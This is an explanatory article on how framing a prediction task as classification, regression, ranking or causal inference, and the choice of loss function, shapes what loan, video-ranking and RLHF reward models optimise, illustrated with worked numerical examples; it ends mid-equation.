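# How the choice between classification, regression, ranking and causal inference changes what a deployed model optimises

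## How a goal becomes a training objective

A predictive model is a program that estimates something unknown about a person or thing from records of earlier cases. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, courts to inform bail decisions, and social media companies to order the posts in a feed. To build one, developers gather past cases, each with facts (such as an applicant's income) and an outcome (such as whether the applicant repaid). A training procedure then adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the outcomes.

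To train a model for a goal such as "lend to people who will benefit and repay", someone has to choose a column in a database to predict, a formula for scoring the predictions, and a rule for acting on them. Researchers call this work problem formulation, which *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) defines as translating a real-world problem into a prediction task. These choices determine what the finished system will be good at, which can differ from what anyone wanted.

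### From goal to deployed behaviour

A training objective starts from a *goal*, which is what the people who deploy the model, or the people it affects, want to happen. Those people may disagree. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out that a bank may want profit while a benevolent planner wants social welfare, and that more data will not settle the conflict.

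Developers then choose the *target*, the recorded variable that they train the model to predict. Often the data doesn't record what they care about, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity in place of the goal. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe an employer who wants personable sales staff but cannot measure "personable", and so predicts sales figures. Lenders also use proxies for creditworthiness. In the worked example of *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026), the target is whether a borrower falls at least 90 days behind on a payment in the next two years. A borrower who is 80 days late four times, or who stops paying in the third year, therefore counts the same as one who always pays on time. The target also doesn't measure whether the loan helped the borrower. Mitchell and colleagues call this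 kind of narrowing "omitted payoff bias".

Training also requires records of the target, and earlier decisions affect which records exist. A bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, a problem known as *selective labels*. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes it as a loop. The decision-maker publishes a model, and the population may change in response. The decision-maker then scores each applicant, accepts those above a threshold, and sees outcomes only for those it accepts. So this year's model partly determines which cases are available to train next year's.

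The *loss function* is the formula that scores each prediction in training, and training adjusts the model to make the average score small. With squared error, if default is recorded as 1 and repayment as 0, predicting 0.1 gives a loss of 0.81 for a borrower who defaults and 0.01 for one who repays. An ordinary average gives every applicant the same weight. Mitchell and colleagues object to a similar assumption in model evaluation, that every wrong refusal does equal harm, because being refused a loan for education will probably change a person's life more than being refused a similar sum for a holiday home.

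Training produces a function from an applicant's features $x$ to a number. For a yes-or-no target, the number is an estimated probability, $R(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$; for a quantity such as profit, it is an expected value, $E[Y \mid X=x]$. A *decision rule* turns that number into an action. The most common rule is a threshold: act if $R(x) > t$. In the delinquency example, a lender might accept borrowers whose risk does not exceed 10%. Raising the threshold to 20% would admit riskier borrowers and make the lender's business rather different, even with the same model. Where to put the threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. The decision also depends on which actions are available. If the only options are "grant" and "deny", the lender cannot offer, for instance, a longer loan at lower interest.

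People may not act on a deployed model's recommendations. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, and largely ignored it. Deployment can also change the outcome being predicted. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) notes that if a lender charges a borrower more because a model predicts trouble repaying, the higher charge can make repayment less likely.

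### Which applicants should get a loan?

So far we have assumed that the lender had already decided what sort of question to ask. That decision is called the *framing*, and the four common framings are classification, regression, ranking and causal inference.

*Classification* sorts cases into categories, such as borrowers who will default within a year and those who won't. *Regression* predicts a quantity, such as the profit from a loan. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a simplified formula for a bank's expected profit, $p z s - (1-p)s$, where $p$ is the probability of repayment, $z$ the interest rate and $s$ the size of the loan. The formula assumes that a default loses the whole sum. *Ranking* puts cases in order, such as borrowers from safest to riskiest. Credit scores have traditionally done something close to this, and *Credit Scores* (2024) describes their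 primary goal as stratifying borrowers by risk of default. *Causal inference* estimates the difference an action makes, such as how granting a loan rather than refusing it changes the outcome for the lender and the borrower. This difference is the *treatment effect*, $Y(1) - Y(0)$, the outcome with the action minus the outcome without it.

The five applicants below are invented, and each asks for €1,000 for one year. We assume every figure is exact, so none of the disagreement can come from prediction errors. The profit column uses the formula above.

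| Applicant | Risk of default | Interest rate | Expected profit on the loan | Effect on the lender | Effect on the borrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 4% | 3% | −€11 | +€49 | +€300 |
| Bruno | 8% | 12% | +€30 | +€30 | −€120 |
| Carol | 12% | 12% | −€14 | −€14 | +€200 |
| Dmitri | 15% | 24% | +€54 | +€54 | +€900 |
| Esther | 20% | 36% | +€88 | +€88 | −€500 |

A lender that classifies, with a cut-off at 10% risk, approves Amina and Bruno.

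A lender that predicts profit, and lends whenever the prediction is positive, approves Bruno, Dmitri and Esther. It turns down Amina, the safest of the five, because her 3% promotional rate doesn't cover her 4% risk.

A lender that has money for three loans and works down a ranking from the safest applicant approves Amina, Bruno and Carol. Carol, who is third, would still be approved if her risk were 40% and everyone below her were riskier, because a ranking doesn't show whether an applicant is safe enough to lend to.

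Finally, a lender that asks what the loan changes, and lends where both sides gain, approves Amina and Dmitri. Amina would move her current account to another bank if this one refused her, which would cost the lender €60, so lending to her is worthwhile even though the loan itself isn't profitable. Dmitri buys a machine for his workshop and earns more. The lender rejects Bruno because he has savings and would otherwise have paid cash, so the loan would only add interest. It rejects Esther because the repayments would make her late with the rent, and Carol because she would gain but the lender would lose.

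The four framings produce four different sets of people from the same table of correct numbers. Bruno gets a loan under three of them, although he is one of the two people whom borrowing leaves worse off.

Some of this disagreement comes from the decision rules rather than the framings. If the ranking lender had money for only two loans, it would pick the same pair as the classifying lender. If all five applicants paid 12%, expected profit would fall as risk rose and turn negative once risk passed 0.12/1.12, or about 10.7%. The profit-predicting lender would then approve Amina and Bruno too. The framings themselves lead to different decisions only when applicants differ in things that one of the targets leaves out, which here are the price of the loan, the customer's other business with the bank, and what the borrower does with the money. Finding out how often that happens among real applicants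 would take data.

Causal inference also differs somewhat in kind from the other three. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (2024) separates three things that a decision-maker might need to know about effects: how large each person's effect is, whether it exceeds some threshold, and who benefits most. These are regression, classification and ranking, applied to a treatment effect instead of a plain outcome. A lender therefore chooses both the quantity it cares about and the form of answer it needs. Nobody observes the same applicant both with and without the loan. Liu and colleagues call effects much harder to estimate than the risk without intervention, and a real lender would struggle most to fill in the last column of the table.

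### Three kinds of error

Real lenders work with estimates, so they can also make the ordinary mistake of *predicting the target badly*. *Credit Scores* reports that borrowers in the "Subprime" band of the conventional score default at an average rate of 44%. The paper's own model places some of these borrowers in the better "Near Prime" band, and they default at 17%. Those whom both methods classify as Subprime default at 48%. The conventional score therefore groups together borrowers whose default rates differ nearly threefold. Developers can find this kind of error by holding back some past cases from training and comparing the model's predictions for them with what happened. *Test accuracy* measures how closely the two match.

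A model can also predict the wrong target well. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, call a predictive algorithm valid when it predicts the quantity that its users think it does. Their example is a model that looks accurate at predicting re-arrest but may be quite inaccurate at predicting crime, because police don't arrest all groups at the same rate for the same conduct. Test accuracy can't reveal this problem because, as Passi and Barocas explain, the test cases usually got their labels through the same process as the training cases, so both sets of labels contain the same mistake. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that racial bias from mismeasured proxies is harder to detect than other algorithmic bias. The best-known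 case is an algorithm that predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their health needs.

A target can be wrong even when it is measured perfectly. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital readmission model that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Hospitals had been sending those patients to intensive care, where better treatment kept them from coming back. The model's predictions matched the records, but using them to decide who could safely go without that care would have been dangerous. This problem is called *decision dependency*, because earlier decisions about the same people shaped the recorded outcomes. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, explain that a model trained on all the records estimates $E[Y \mid X]$, the expected outcome under past decisions, whereas the decision often calls for $E[Y(0) \mid X]$, the expected outcome if nobody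 intervenes.

An organisation can also choose the right target, predict it accurately, and still *act wrongly on a good prediction*. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that correctly flags a student as likely to leave school. The student is planning to move to another city, so tutoring won't help. In the loan table, Esther's 20% risk is exactly right, but the lender could refuse her, charge her 36%, or offer her a smaller loan over a longer period. The risk figure alone doesn't determine which the lender should choose, and a test of the model's accuracy would give the same result in each case.

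Of the three, only poor prediction shows up in test accuracy, and only if the test cases resemble the people on whom the model will be used. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial risk tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so thresholds that suited the original population lead to too much detention. Lenders have a similar problem because their test cases are people they already approved. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) proposes a way of judging credit models that also uses data on rejected applicants, and estimates that it would raise one microlender's expected return per dollar lent by up to 5.7%. That figure is a profit forecast, and it relies on inferred outcomes for the rejected applicants.

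### What different kinds of evidence can establish

If test accuracy misses most of these gaps, the evidence for them has to come from somewhere else.

*Theory* can show that a gap must open, or can't, under stated conditions. For example, Liu and colleagues cite a result that prediction alone is adequate for targeting help exactly when a single action improves the outcome for everybody. A proof can't establish whether a loan at 24% is such an action.

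In a *field experiment*, researchers randomly assign people to different treatments, so a difference in outcomes beyond chance is an effect of the assignment. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year trial at Georgia State University, which found that a data-driven advising protocol raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial is good evidence about the protocol as a whole at that university, but it doesn't by itself show how much of the gain came from the predictions and how much from the advisers, or whether another university would see the same gain. The caseworkers in the pilot ignored the recommendations, so their clients' outcomes are weak evidence of whether the recommendations were any good.

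Company accounts are often the only source on what a commercial system optimises and why its owners changed it. They are weaker evidence that a change worked, because outsiders can seldom check the measurements. Epic, a large American health-software company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues report that hundreds of hospitals used the tool before an independent study in 2021 found an AUC of 0.63.

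Administrative records, such as loan files and school registers, cover large numbers of real decisions over many years. However, some of the reasons for those decisions, such as a loan officer's impression of the applicant, were never recorded. A difference in outcomes between approved and refused applicants may therefore reflect those reasons rather than the effect of the loan. Where an institution followed a strict cut-off, researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing people just above it with people just below it, who should be nearly alike in everything but the decision. The result applies to people near the cut-off, and applicants far below it may respond quite differently.

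## What classification, regression and ranking losses teach a model to report

Suppose a video platform wants to predict how long someone will watch a video. Even a model with unlimited data and no limit on the patterns it can represent can't get every case right, because people with identical records watch for different lengths of time. The most it can learn is the *distribution*, meaning how often each watch time occurs among people with the same records. But it has to output a single number, and the loss function determines which summary of the distribution it outputs.

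### The best single number under each loss

Write $Y$ for the outcome and $m$ for the model's prediction. With *squared error*, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$E[(Y-m)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (E[Y]-m)^2$$

The first part is the spread of the outcomes, which no prediction can change. The second is zero when $m$ equals the mean, so a model that minimises squared error outputs the mean.

*Absolute error*, $|Y-m|$, is lowest on average when $m$ is the median. Raising $m$ slightly increases the error for every outcome below $m$ and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above, so the average is lowest when half the outcomes lie on each side. *Quantile loss* multiplies the error by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 when the prediction is too low, and by $1-\alpha$ when it is too high. By the same argument, the best prediction has a share $\alpha$ of the outcomes below it. *Decision-Focused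 Learning* (Liu, 2026) works through the classic example, in which a seller who pays $c$ for each item in stock and loses $p$ for each missed sale should order up to the $(p-c)/p$ quantile of demand. If a loaf costs €1 and a missed sale costs €4, the baker should bake enough to meet demand on 75% of days, rather than the mean demand, however accurately that is forecast.

For a yes-or-no target, developers usually use *log loss*, which is $-\log p$ if the event happens and $-\log(1-p)$ if it doesn't, where $p$ is the model's output. If the event happens in a share $q$ of similar cases, the average loss is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$. This is smallest when $p=q$, so the best output is the true probability. Squared error on zeros and ones gives the same answer, because the mean minimises it and the mean is the share of ones. Absolute error is minimised by the median, which is zero when most of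 the outcomes are zeros. A model that minimised it would therefore predict 0 for all five loan applicants in the previous section, even though their risks of default ran from 4% to 20%.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a mismatch between the forecast and the error measure can make a constant guess score better than a forecast based on full knowledge of the process. The paper simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset whose value is usually small and occasionally large, and compared three forecasters. A statistician who knew the process predicted the true mean each day, an optimist always predicted 5, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. The statistician had a much lower squared error than the pessimist, 5.07 against 7.61. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error rewards predicting the median, which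 for this asset is less than half the mean, and 0.05 was a tolerable guess at it. The statistician could have scored 0.86 by reporting the median if she had known that the forecasts would be judged on absolute error.

Percentage error pulls predictions lower still, because it divides each miss by the actual outcome and so gives small outcomes the most weight. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it. A firm that uses it to choose a sales forecast will tend to choose one that is too low. Gneiting also noted that some quantities have no matching loss. One is conditional value-at-risk, which banks use to measure the average financial loss in their worst few per cent of outcomes. A lender can't obtain it by changing the formula that scores single predictions.

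### Why a logged target understates the mean

Amounts such as watch time, spending and profit often have a few enormous values. Those values dominate training under squared error, so developers commonly take the logarithm of the target to reduce their influence. The model then learns the mean of the logarithm. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) shows more generally that if we transform the outcome with a function $h$ and score predictions with a loss that fits the mean, the best prediction is $E[h(Y)]$. Exponentiating the model's prediction therefore gives $\exp(E[\log Y])$, which is smaller than $E[Y]$ unless every outcome is the same.

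If nine viewers watch for 1 minute and one watches for 100, the mean is 10.9 minutes, but the model trained on the logarithm of watch time would predict 1.6 minutes. If the tenth viewer watched for 1,000 minutes instead, the mean would rise to 100.9, but the prediction would rise only to 2.0.

When the logged values follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the true mean is $e^{s^2/2}$ times the model's prediction after it is converted back from logs. That factor is 1.65 for $s=1$ and 7.4 for $s=2$. If $s$ were the same for every video, a platform could correct the predictions by multiplying them all by one constant, and the order of the videos would be right even without the correction. In practice, some videos have a far wider spread of watch times than others, and a model trained on logged values will rank those videos too low.

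### Which of two videos should come first?

Suppose 60% of viewers click video A and watch it for 1 minute, while 20% click video B and watch it for 10 minutes. Everyone else watches nothing. A platform has perfect models of this behaviour and must put one video at the top.

| What the model predicts | Video A | Video B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a click | 0.6 | 0.2 | A |
| Mean watch time (minutes) | 0.6 | 2.0 | B |
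| Median watch time | 1 | 0 | A |
| 90th percentile of watch time | 1 | 10 | B |
| Watch time via logs, converted back | 0.52 | 0.62 | B, just |

Classification ranks A above B, and ordinary regression ranks B above A. The lower rows all come from regression on the same watch times, yet their rankings also differ, so the framing alone doesn't determine the ranking. The median depends entirely on whether more than half of viewers click, so B's median would jump from 0 to 10 if its click rate rose from 49% to 51%.

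The last row uses $\log(1+\text{minutes})$ because zero has no logarithm. With this change, B's score falls from more than three times A's to about a fifth higher than A's. If B's viewers stayed for 7 minutes instead of 10, a model trained on the log values would rate the two videos equally, although B's mean would still be 1.4 minutes against A's 0.6. Below 7 minutes, it would rank A first.

The best order depends on the platform's goal. A platform that sells advertising by the minute has a reason to prefer the mean, while one that wants most visitors to find something they like might reasonably prefer the click rate or the median. A later section discusses YouTube's move to a model of watch time.

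### Losses that learn an order

The losses so far score one prediction at a time, which search engine researchers call the *pointwise* approach. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) compares this approach with losses that score several items together.

A *pairwise* loss compares two items shown for the same search or to the same user, one of which the person clicked and one they didn't. The loss is $-\log\sigma(s_{\text{clicked}}-s_{\text{unclicked}})$, where the $s$ are the model's scores and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the clicked item scores much higher than the unclicked one.

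We can work out what a perfect model learns about the two videos. If clicks on A and B are independent, 48% of viewers click only A and 8% click only B. The other viewers click both or neither and contribute nothing to the loss. Among those who do contribute, $0.48/0.56$, or 86%, chose A, so the loss is smallest when $\sigma(s_A-s_B)=0.86$, which means a difference of about 1.79. (Bai and colleagues state the minimum as the plain probability that one item beats the other. That would be 0.48 here and would put A slightly below B, so it holds only where ties can't occur.)

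Scores of 0.41 for A and −1.39 for B have this difference, and $\sigma$ turns them into 0.6 and 0.2, the true click probabilities. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the difference and the loss unchanged, so training does not favour the first pair over the second, yet $\sigma$ turns the new scores into 0.996 and 0.974. The added constant can also vary from one user to the next, since no pair contains items from two users.

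The lender that ranked its applicants in the previous section would have the same problem. A pairwise model of default gives applicants with risks of 8% and 12% almost the same score difference as applicants with risks of 30% and 40%, so the lender can't tell from the scores alone which score corresponds to a 10% risk.

*Listwise* losses are computed over a whole list at once. The popular softmax version converts scores into shares, $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$, and when the loss is at its minimum, each item's share equals its click probability divided by the sum of click probabilities in the list. For A and B the shares are 75% and 25%. Two videos with click rates of 6% and 2% would have the same shares, so this loss can't distinguish a page of popular videos from a page of unpopular ones. *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* (2021) calls losses of both kinds translation-invariant,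 because adding a constant to every score leaves them unchanged.

The usual measures of ranking quality also depend only on the order of the scores. AUC, the measure that Epic quoted for its sepsis tool, is the same for a model that gives every borrower a tenth of their true default risk as for one that gives the true risk. (The next section discusses AUC's other weaknesses when some errors do more harm than others.) *Normalised discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG) puts more weight on the top of the list. An item with relevance grade $y_i$ in position $k$ adds $(2^{y_i}-1)/\log_2(k+1)$ to the list's total, and NDCG divides that total by the highest total that any order of the same items could give.

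Suppose three search results have relevance grades of 2, 1 and 0. Their ideal order has a discounted cumulative gain (DCG) of 3.63, and NDCG divides the DCG of any other order by that total. Swapping the top two results lowers NDCG from 1 to 0.80, while swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.96, although each swap puts one pair in the wrong order. Because the divisor is the best total possible for the results being ranked, a list of three nearly useless results can still have an NDCG of 1.

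A model can rank items well even when its scores are poor estimates of probability. Bai and colleagues trained the same neural network with different losses on three public sets of search queries. The softmax ranker beat the pointwise model on NDCG in two of the three. But when they read its scores as probabilities, its log loss was 24, 16 and 61 on the three sets, compared with 0.60, 0.43 and 0.06 for the pointwise model. Predicting 50% every time would give a log loss of 0.69.

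Developers can restore the level afterwards. *Platt scaling* fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, so that $\sigma(as+b)$ matches recorded outcomes. It reduced the softmax ranker's log loss to 0.61, 0.50 and 0.06 without changing the order of the results. *MLPlatt* (2026) develops a more flexible version that turns ranking scores into click probabilities.

The other approach is to train on a pointwise and a listwise loss together. Adding log loss to softmax creates a conflict because, for the two videos, log loss is lowest at a score difference of 1.79 and softmax at 1.10. Bai and colleagues removed the conflict by computing the shares from $\sigma(s_i)$ instead of $e^{s_i}$, so that the true probabilities minimise both losses. Google, their employer, tested the result on millions of YouTube Search users and reported 0.66% more click-through and 0.31% fewer abandoned searches. Both measure clicking,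 which the model predicts, so the test doesn't show whether people found better videos. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) lists six such joint methods, including Bai and colleagues'.

### Weighted sums of predicted actions

Many social media feeds avoid choosing a single target. They predict several actions for each post, such as a like, a reply, a share or a complaint, and sort the posts by

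$$\text{score} = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_kp_k$$

where each $p$ is the predicted probability or amount of an action and each $w$ is a weight that staff have set by hand. Training fits the $p$'s to records of what users did. No data of that kind can determine the $w$'s, because they express how much the company values a reply compared with a like.

Suppose the video platform gives one point for each minute watched and $w$ points for each click. A scores $0.6w+0.6$ and B scores $0.2w+2.0$, so B comes first if a click is worth less than 3.5 minutes of viewing, and A comes first if it is worth more. The platform can reverse the order by changing $w$ alone, and improving the two predictive models would not remove this dependence on $w$. Anyone who wants to know what such a feed optimises therefore has to look at the weights.

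The predictions must be on a common scale for the weights to have their intended effect. If the reply model predicts twice as many replies as occur, that has the same effect as doubling the weight on replies. Adding up raw pairwise scores is worse, because they behave like log odds. On that scale, doubling a post's chance of a reply from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as raising its chance of a like from 33% to 50%. This is one reason platforms want rankers whose outputs are also good probabilities.

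### Reward models are rankers

Developers of chatbots use pairwise ranking to turn human judgements into a training signal. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers train a *reward model* on many such choices, so that it gives every response a score, and then adjust the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. The standard reward model follows the *Bradley–Terry* formula,

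$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $y \succ y'$ means that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. It leads to the same loss as the pairwise model of clicks. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, a single score is therefore not the probability that a response is correct, and a system that uses it to decide which responses are safe to show needs a separate calibration step.

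Raters also disagree, and the data usually don't record why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Its example is a chatbot that advises American students on college applications. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less.

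In an invented example, the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who are poor and −1 point to the other 80%, whom it annoys. Its average value is $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$, so the response should include it. A model trained with squared error on users' point ratings would have learned that average. With pairwise choices, however, 80% of comparisons favour the response without the information. Video B is similar in that a minority of viewers get a lot out of it.

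Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model that has unlimited data and can give each response any score ranks responses in order of their *Borda counts*. A response's Borda count is the average chance that a rater chooses it over another response drawn at random.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Where the loss is smallest, its slope with respect to each score must be zero, and that condition works out as

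$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;=\; \text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y\succ z)$$

for every response $y$. The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side rises whenever $r(y)$ rises, so a higher count always goes with a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Zermelo, well before anyone had a chatbot to train. What the 2023 result added was the case where raters differ for reasons that nobody recorded.

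Borda follows the majority when there are only two responses, but it can go against the majority when there are three or more. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example, and the following percentages fit its pattern. Raters prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons, but its average win rate is 55% and B's is 59%, so the reward model scores B highest and the chatbot learns to produce B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known faults of Borda that RLHF inherits.

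Whether this is a fault depends on how one wants a model to handle disagreement among raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda is equivalent to replacing each rater's valuation of a response with its percentile among all the responses, then averaging across raters. This shrinks extreme valuations, which hurts the low-income students, but they also point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring responses that nobody strongly objects to, and note the classic complaint that these can be bland.

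Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pairwise ranking matches the ranking by average value if raters' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition because the deviations are much larger for one response than for the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can recover the average in every case from comparisons alone, so adding more raters of the same kind won't solve the problem.

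Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs of responses by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The models' input did not show which criterion applied. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the one trained on harmlessness and 25% for the one trained on both. A variant that predicts a range of scores for each response, and ranks responses by the low end of that range, reduced the 25% to 13%. On ordinary prompts, it ranked the more helpful response higher 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model. The experiment tested reward models, and Siththaranjan and colleagues inferred from the results how a chatbot would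 behave.

To measure how much users lose, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the best achievable average satisfaction with what a method delivers in the worst case. Their bounds depend on $\beta$, which measures how reliably a rater picks the response that he or she values more. For large $\beta$, the best possible average can be at least about $\beta$ times what RLHF achieves, even without a penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. When each rater gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about $\beta/2$. *Nash learning* reaches that limit. It trains the chatbot so that raters would prefer its responses to any rival's at least half the time, without using a single score. With the drift penalty, RLHF's worst-case ratio can grow exponentially in $\beta$, while Nash learning's stays at about $\beta/2$. These ratios are for the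 least favourable populations possible, and ordinary users could be much closer to the best case.

Better data would also help, though researchers differ on how much is enough. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that developers can't identify the types of rater from pairwise choices and need rankings of three or more responses. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons from each rater are enough, given some assumptions about how preferences are structured. Either way, developers need to be able to link several judgements to the same person.

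A seemingly minor step in cleaning the data may also replace Borda with a different voting rule before training begins. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks responses by how many contests they win, so A would beat B in the example above.

### Limited models and limited data

So far we have assumed a perfect model. For such a model, some choices of loss are harmless, because log loss and squared error on a yes-or-no target both lead it to predict the true probability. Real models can't fit every pattern, so they make errors, and the loss function affects where those errors occur.

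Liu illustrates this with a driver who chooses between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on travel conditions, $x$, which range from 0 to 8. The true relationship is curved, but the model can only fit a straight line. The line with the smallest squared error fits the data well overall and crosses a cost of 1 at $x=4$. The true curve crosses near $x=1$, so the driver takes the wrong route whenever $x$ is between the two crossings. Another line fits much worse but crosses in the right place. If the model could fit the true curve, there would be no trade-off between fitting the data and choosing the right route, because the true mean cost leads to the right route for every $x$.

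A reward model can give the lower score to a response that every rater prefers. This can't happen when each response's score is fitted separately, but practical reward models compute scores from shared features of the text. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and others showing that it can happen in a simple model of this kind. Because all the scores depend on the same few parameters, the model can fit most of the comparisons by reversing the order of a pair on which the raters were unanimous.

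Adding features doesn't necessarily fix this. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) consider three responses where raters prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each by two to one. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. A reward model with coarse features may treat two of the responses as identical, which hides the conflict, while a model with finer features distinguishes them but can't fit the preferences. In the paper's experiments on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

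Developers may also choose the wrong quantity to estimate because they have little data. If the video platform shows B to ten people, there is an 11% chance that none of them clicks. B's average watch time is then zero, and the platform ranks A first even though it chose the right quantity. Click rates and logged watch times are steadier in small samples, which makes them attractive to developers. But a platform that switches to them also changes which video it prefers when data are plentiful.

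One response is *decision-focused learning*, which Liu reviews. Its loss measures how much worse the action chosen from a prediction turns out than the best action in hindsight. For the driver, this loss would favour the line that crosses at $x=1$. It is hard to minimise because small changes in a prediction usually don't change the decision, which leaves the gradient at zero, so researchers mostly substitute smoother formulas. Liu also reports that a model that can represent the truth learns more from the same amount of data with an ordinary prediction loss than with a decision-focused one.

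The method therefore helps most when a model is too simple to fit all the data well and the decision depends on a known cut-off. For example, it would help a lender with a 10% cut-off if a simple model fits the many applicants with a 1% or 2% risk well but misjudges those near 10%. The lender can train the model this way only after deciding what a wrong approval and a wrong refusal each cost.

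## When one kind of error costs more than another

Suppose a lender earns €200 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €2,000 on one that ends in default. If an applicant's probability of default is $p$, the expected profit from approving the loan is

$$200(1-p)-2000p = 200-2200p$$

Refusing earns nothing, so the lender should approve only if $p$ is below 200/2,200, or 9.1%. Standard classification methods minimise the number of errors, which implies a cut-off of 50%. With that cut-off, the lender would approve an applicant with a 30% risk and an expected loss of €460, even if the risk estimate were exactly right.

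### Whose losses count?

The loan also affects the borrower. Suppose a borrower who repays gains €50 from the loan, while one who defaults suffers €2,000 of harm through collection fees and a damaged credit record. Counting both lender and borrower, a repaid loan is worth €250 and a default costs €4,000, so the cut-off falls to 250/4,250, or 5.9%.

An applicant with a 7% risk falls between the two cut-offs. On average, the lender would gain €46 from the loan and the borrower would lose €93.50. If only the borrower's stakes counted, the cut-off would be 50/2,050, or 2.4%. A lender can't choose among the three cut-offs by collecting more repayment data. A lender that uses 9.1% gives the borrower's losses no weight, even if nobody there has discussed whether to do so.

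Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule. Write $c_{ij}$ for the cost of decision $i$ when the truth is $j$, where decision 1 is refusing the loan and truth 1 is a default. The lender should refuse when the risk is at least

$$p^*=\frac{c_{10}-c_{00}}{(c_{10}-c_{00})+(c_{01}-c_{11})}$$

The first difference is what the lender loses by refusing a good borrower instead of approving them, and the second is what it loses by approving a defaulter instead of refusing them. Only their ratio matters. Both should be positive. If one is negative and the other positive, the lender does best by making the same decision for every applicant and doesn't need a model.

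Elkan advises measuring every outcome against the lender's position before the decision, because people who list costs can easily measure them from different baselines. His example is the cost table published with a German credit dataset, which assigns 5 to approving a defaulter, 1 to refusing a good borrower and 0 to the two correct decisions. But refusing any applicant leaves the bank with the same money, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. Measured from the bank's starting position, a default loses 5, a repaid loan earns 1 and a refusal changes nothing. A bank with one customer for each of the four outcomes therefore ends up 4 worse off, and a bank with four repaid loans ends up 4 better off. The difference between the two banks is 8, but the table gives 6.

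This mistake doesn't change who gets a loan, because the cut-off is 1/6 with either table, but it misleads people who compare totals across banks with different customers. Counting the same money twice does more damage. If our lender records €200 as a gain when it approves a good borrower and also as a loss when it refuses one, its cut-off rises from 200/2,200, or 9.1%, to 400/2,400, or 16.7%, and it approves applicants whose expected loss is as much as €167.

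### Where the costs can enter

The lender can train an ordinary model to estimate the probability of default, then apply the 9.1% cut-off to its estimates. This doesn't affect the model's calibration, and if the cost of a default changes, the lender only has to change the cut-off.

It can also put the costs into training and keep the 50% cut-off. With *class weights*, the loss on each defaulted loan counts ten times as much as the loss on each repaid one. If the true risk is $q$, the output that minimises the weighted log loss is

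$$s=\frac{10q}{10q+(1-q)}$$

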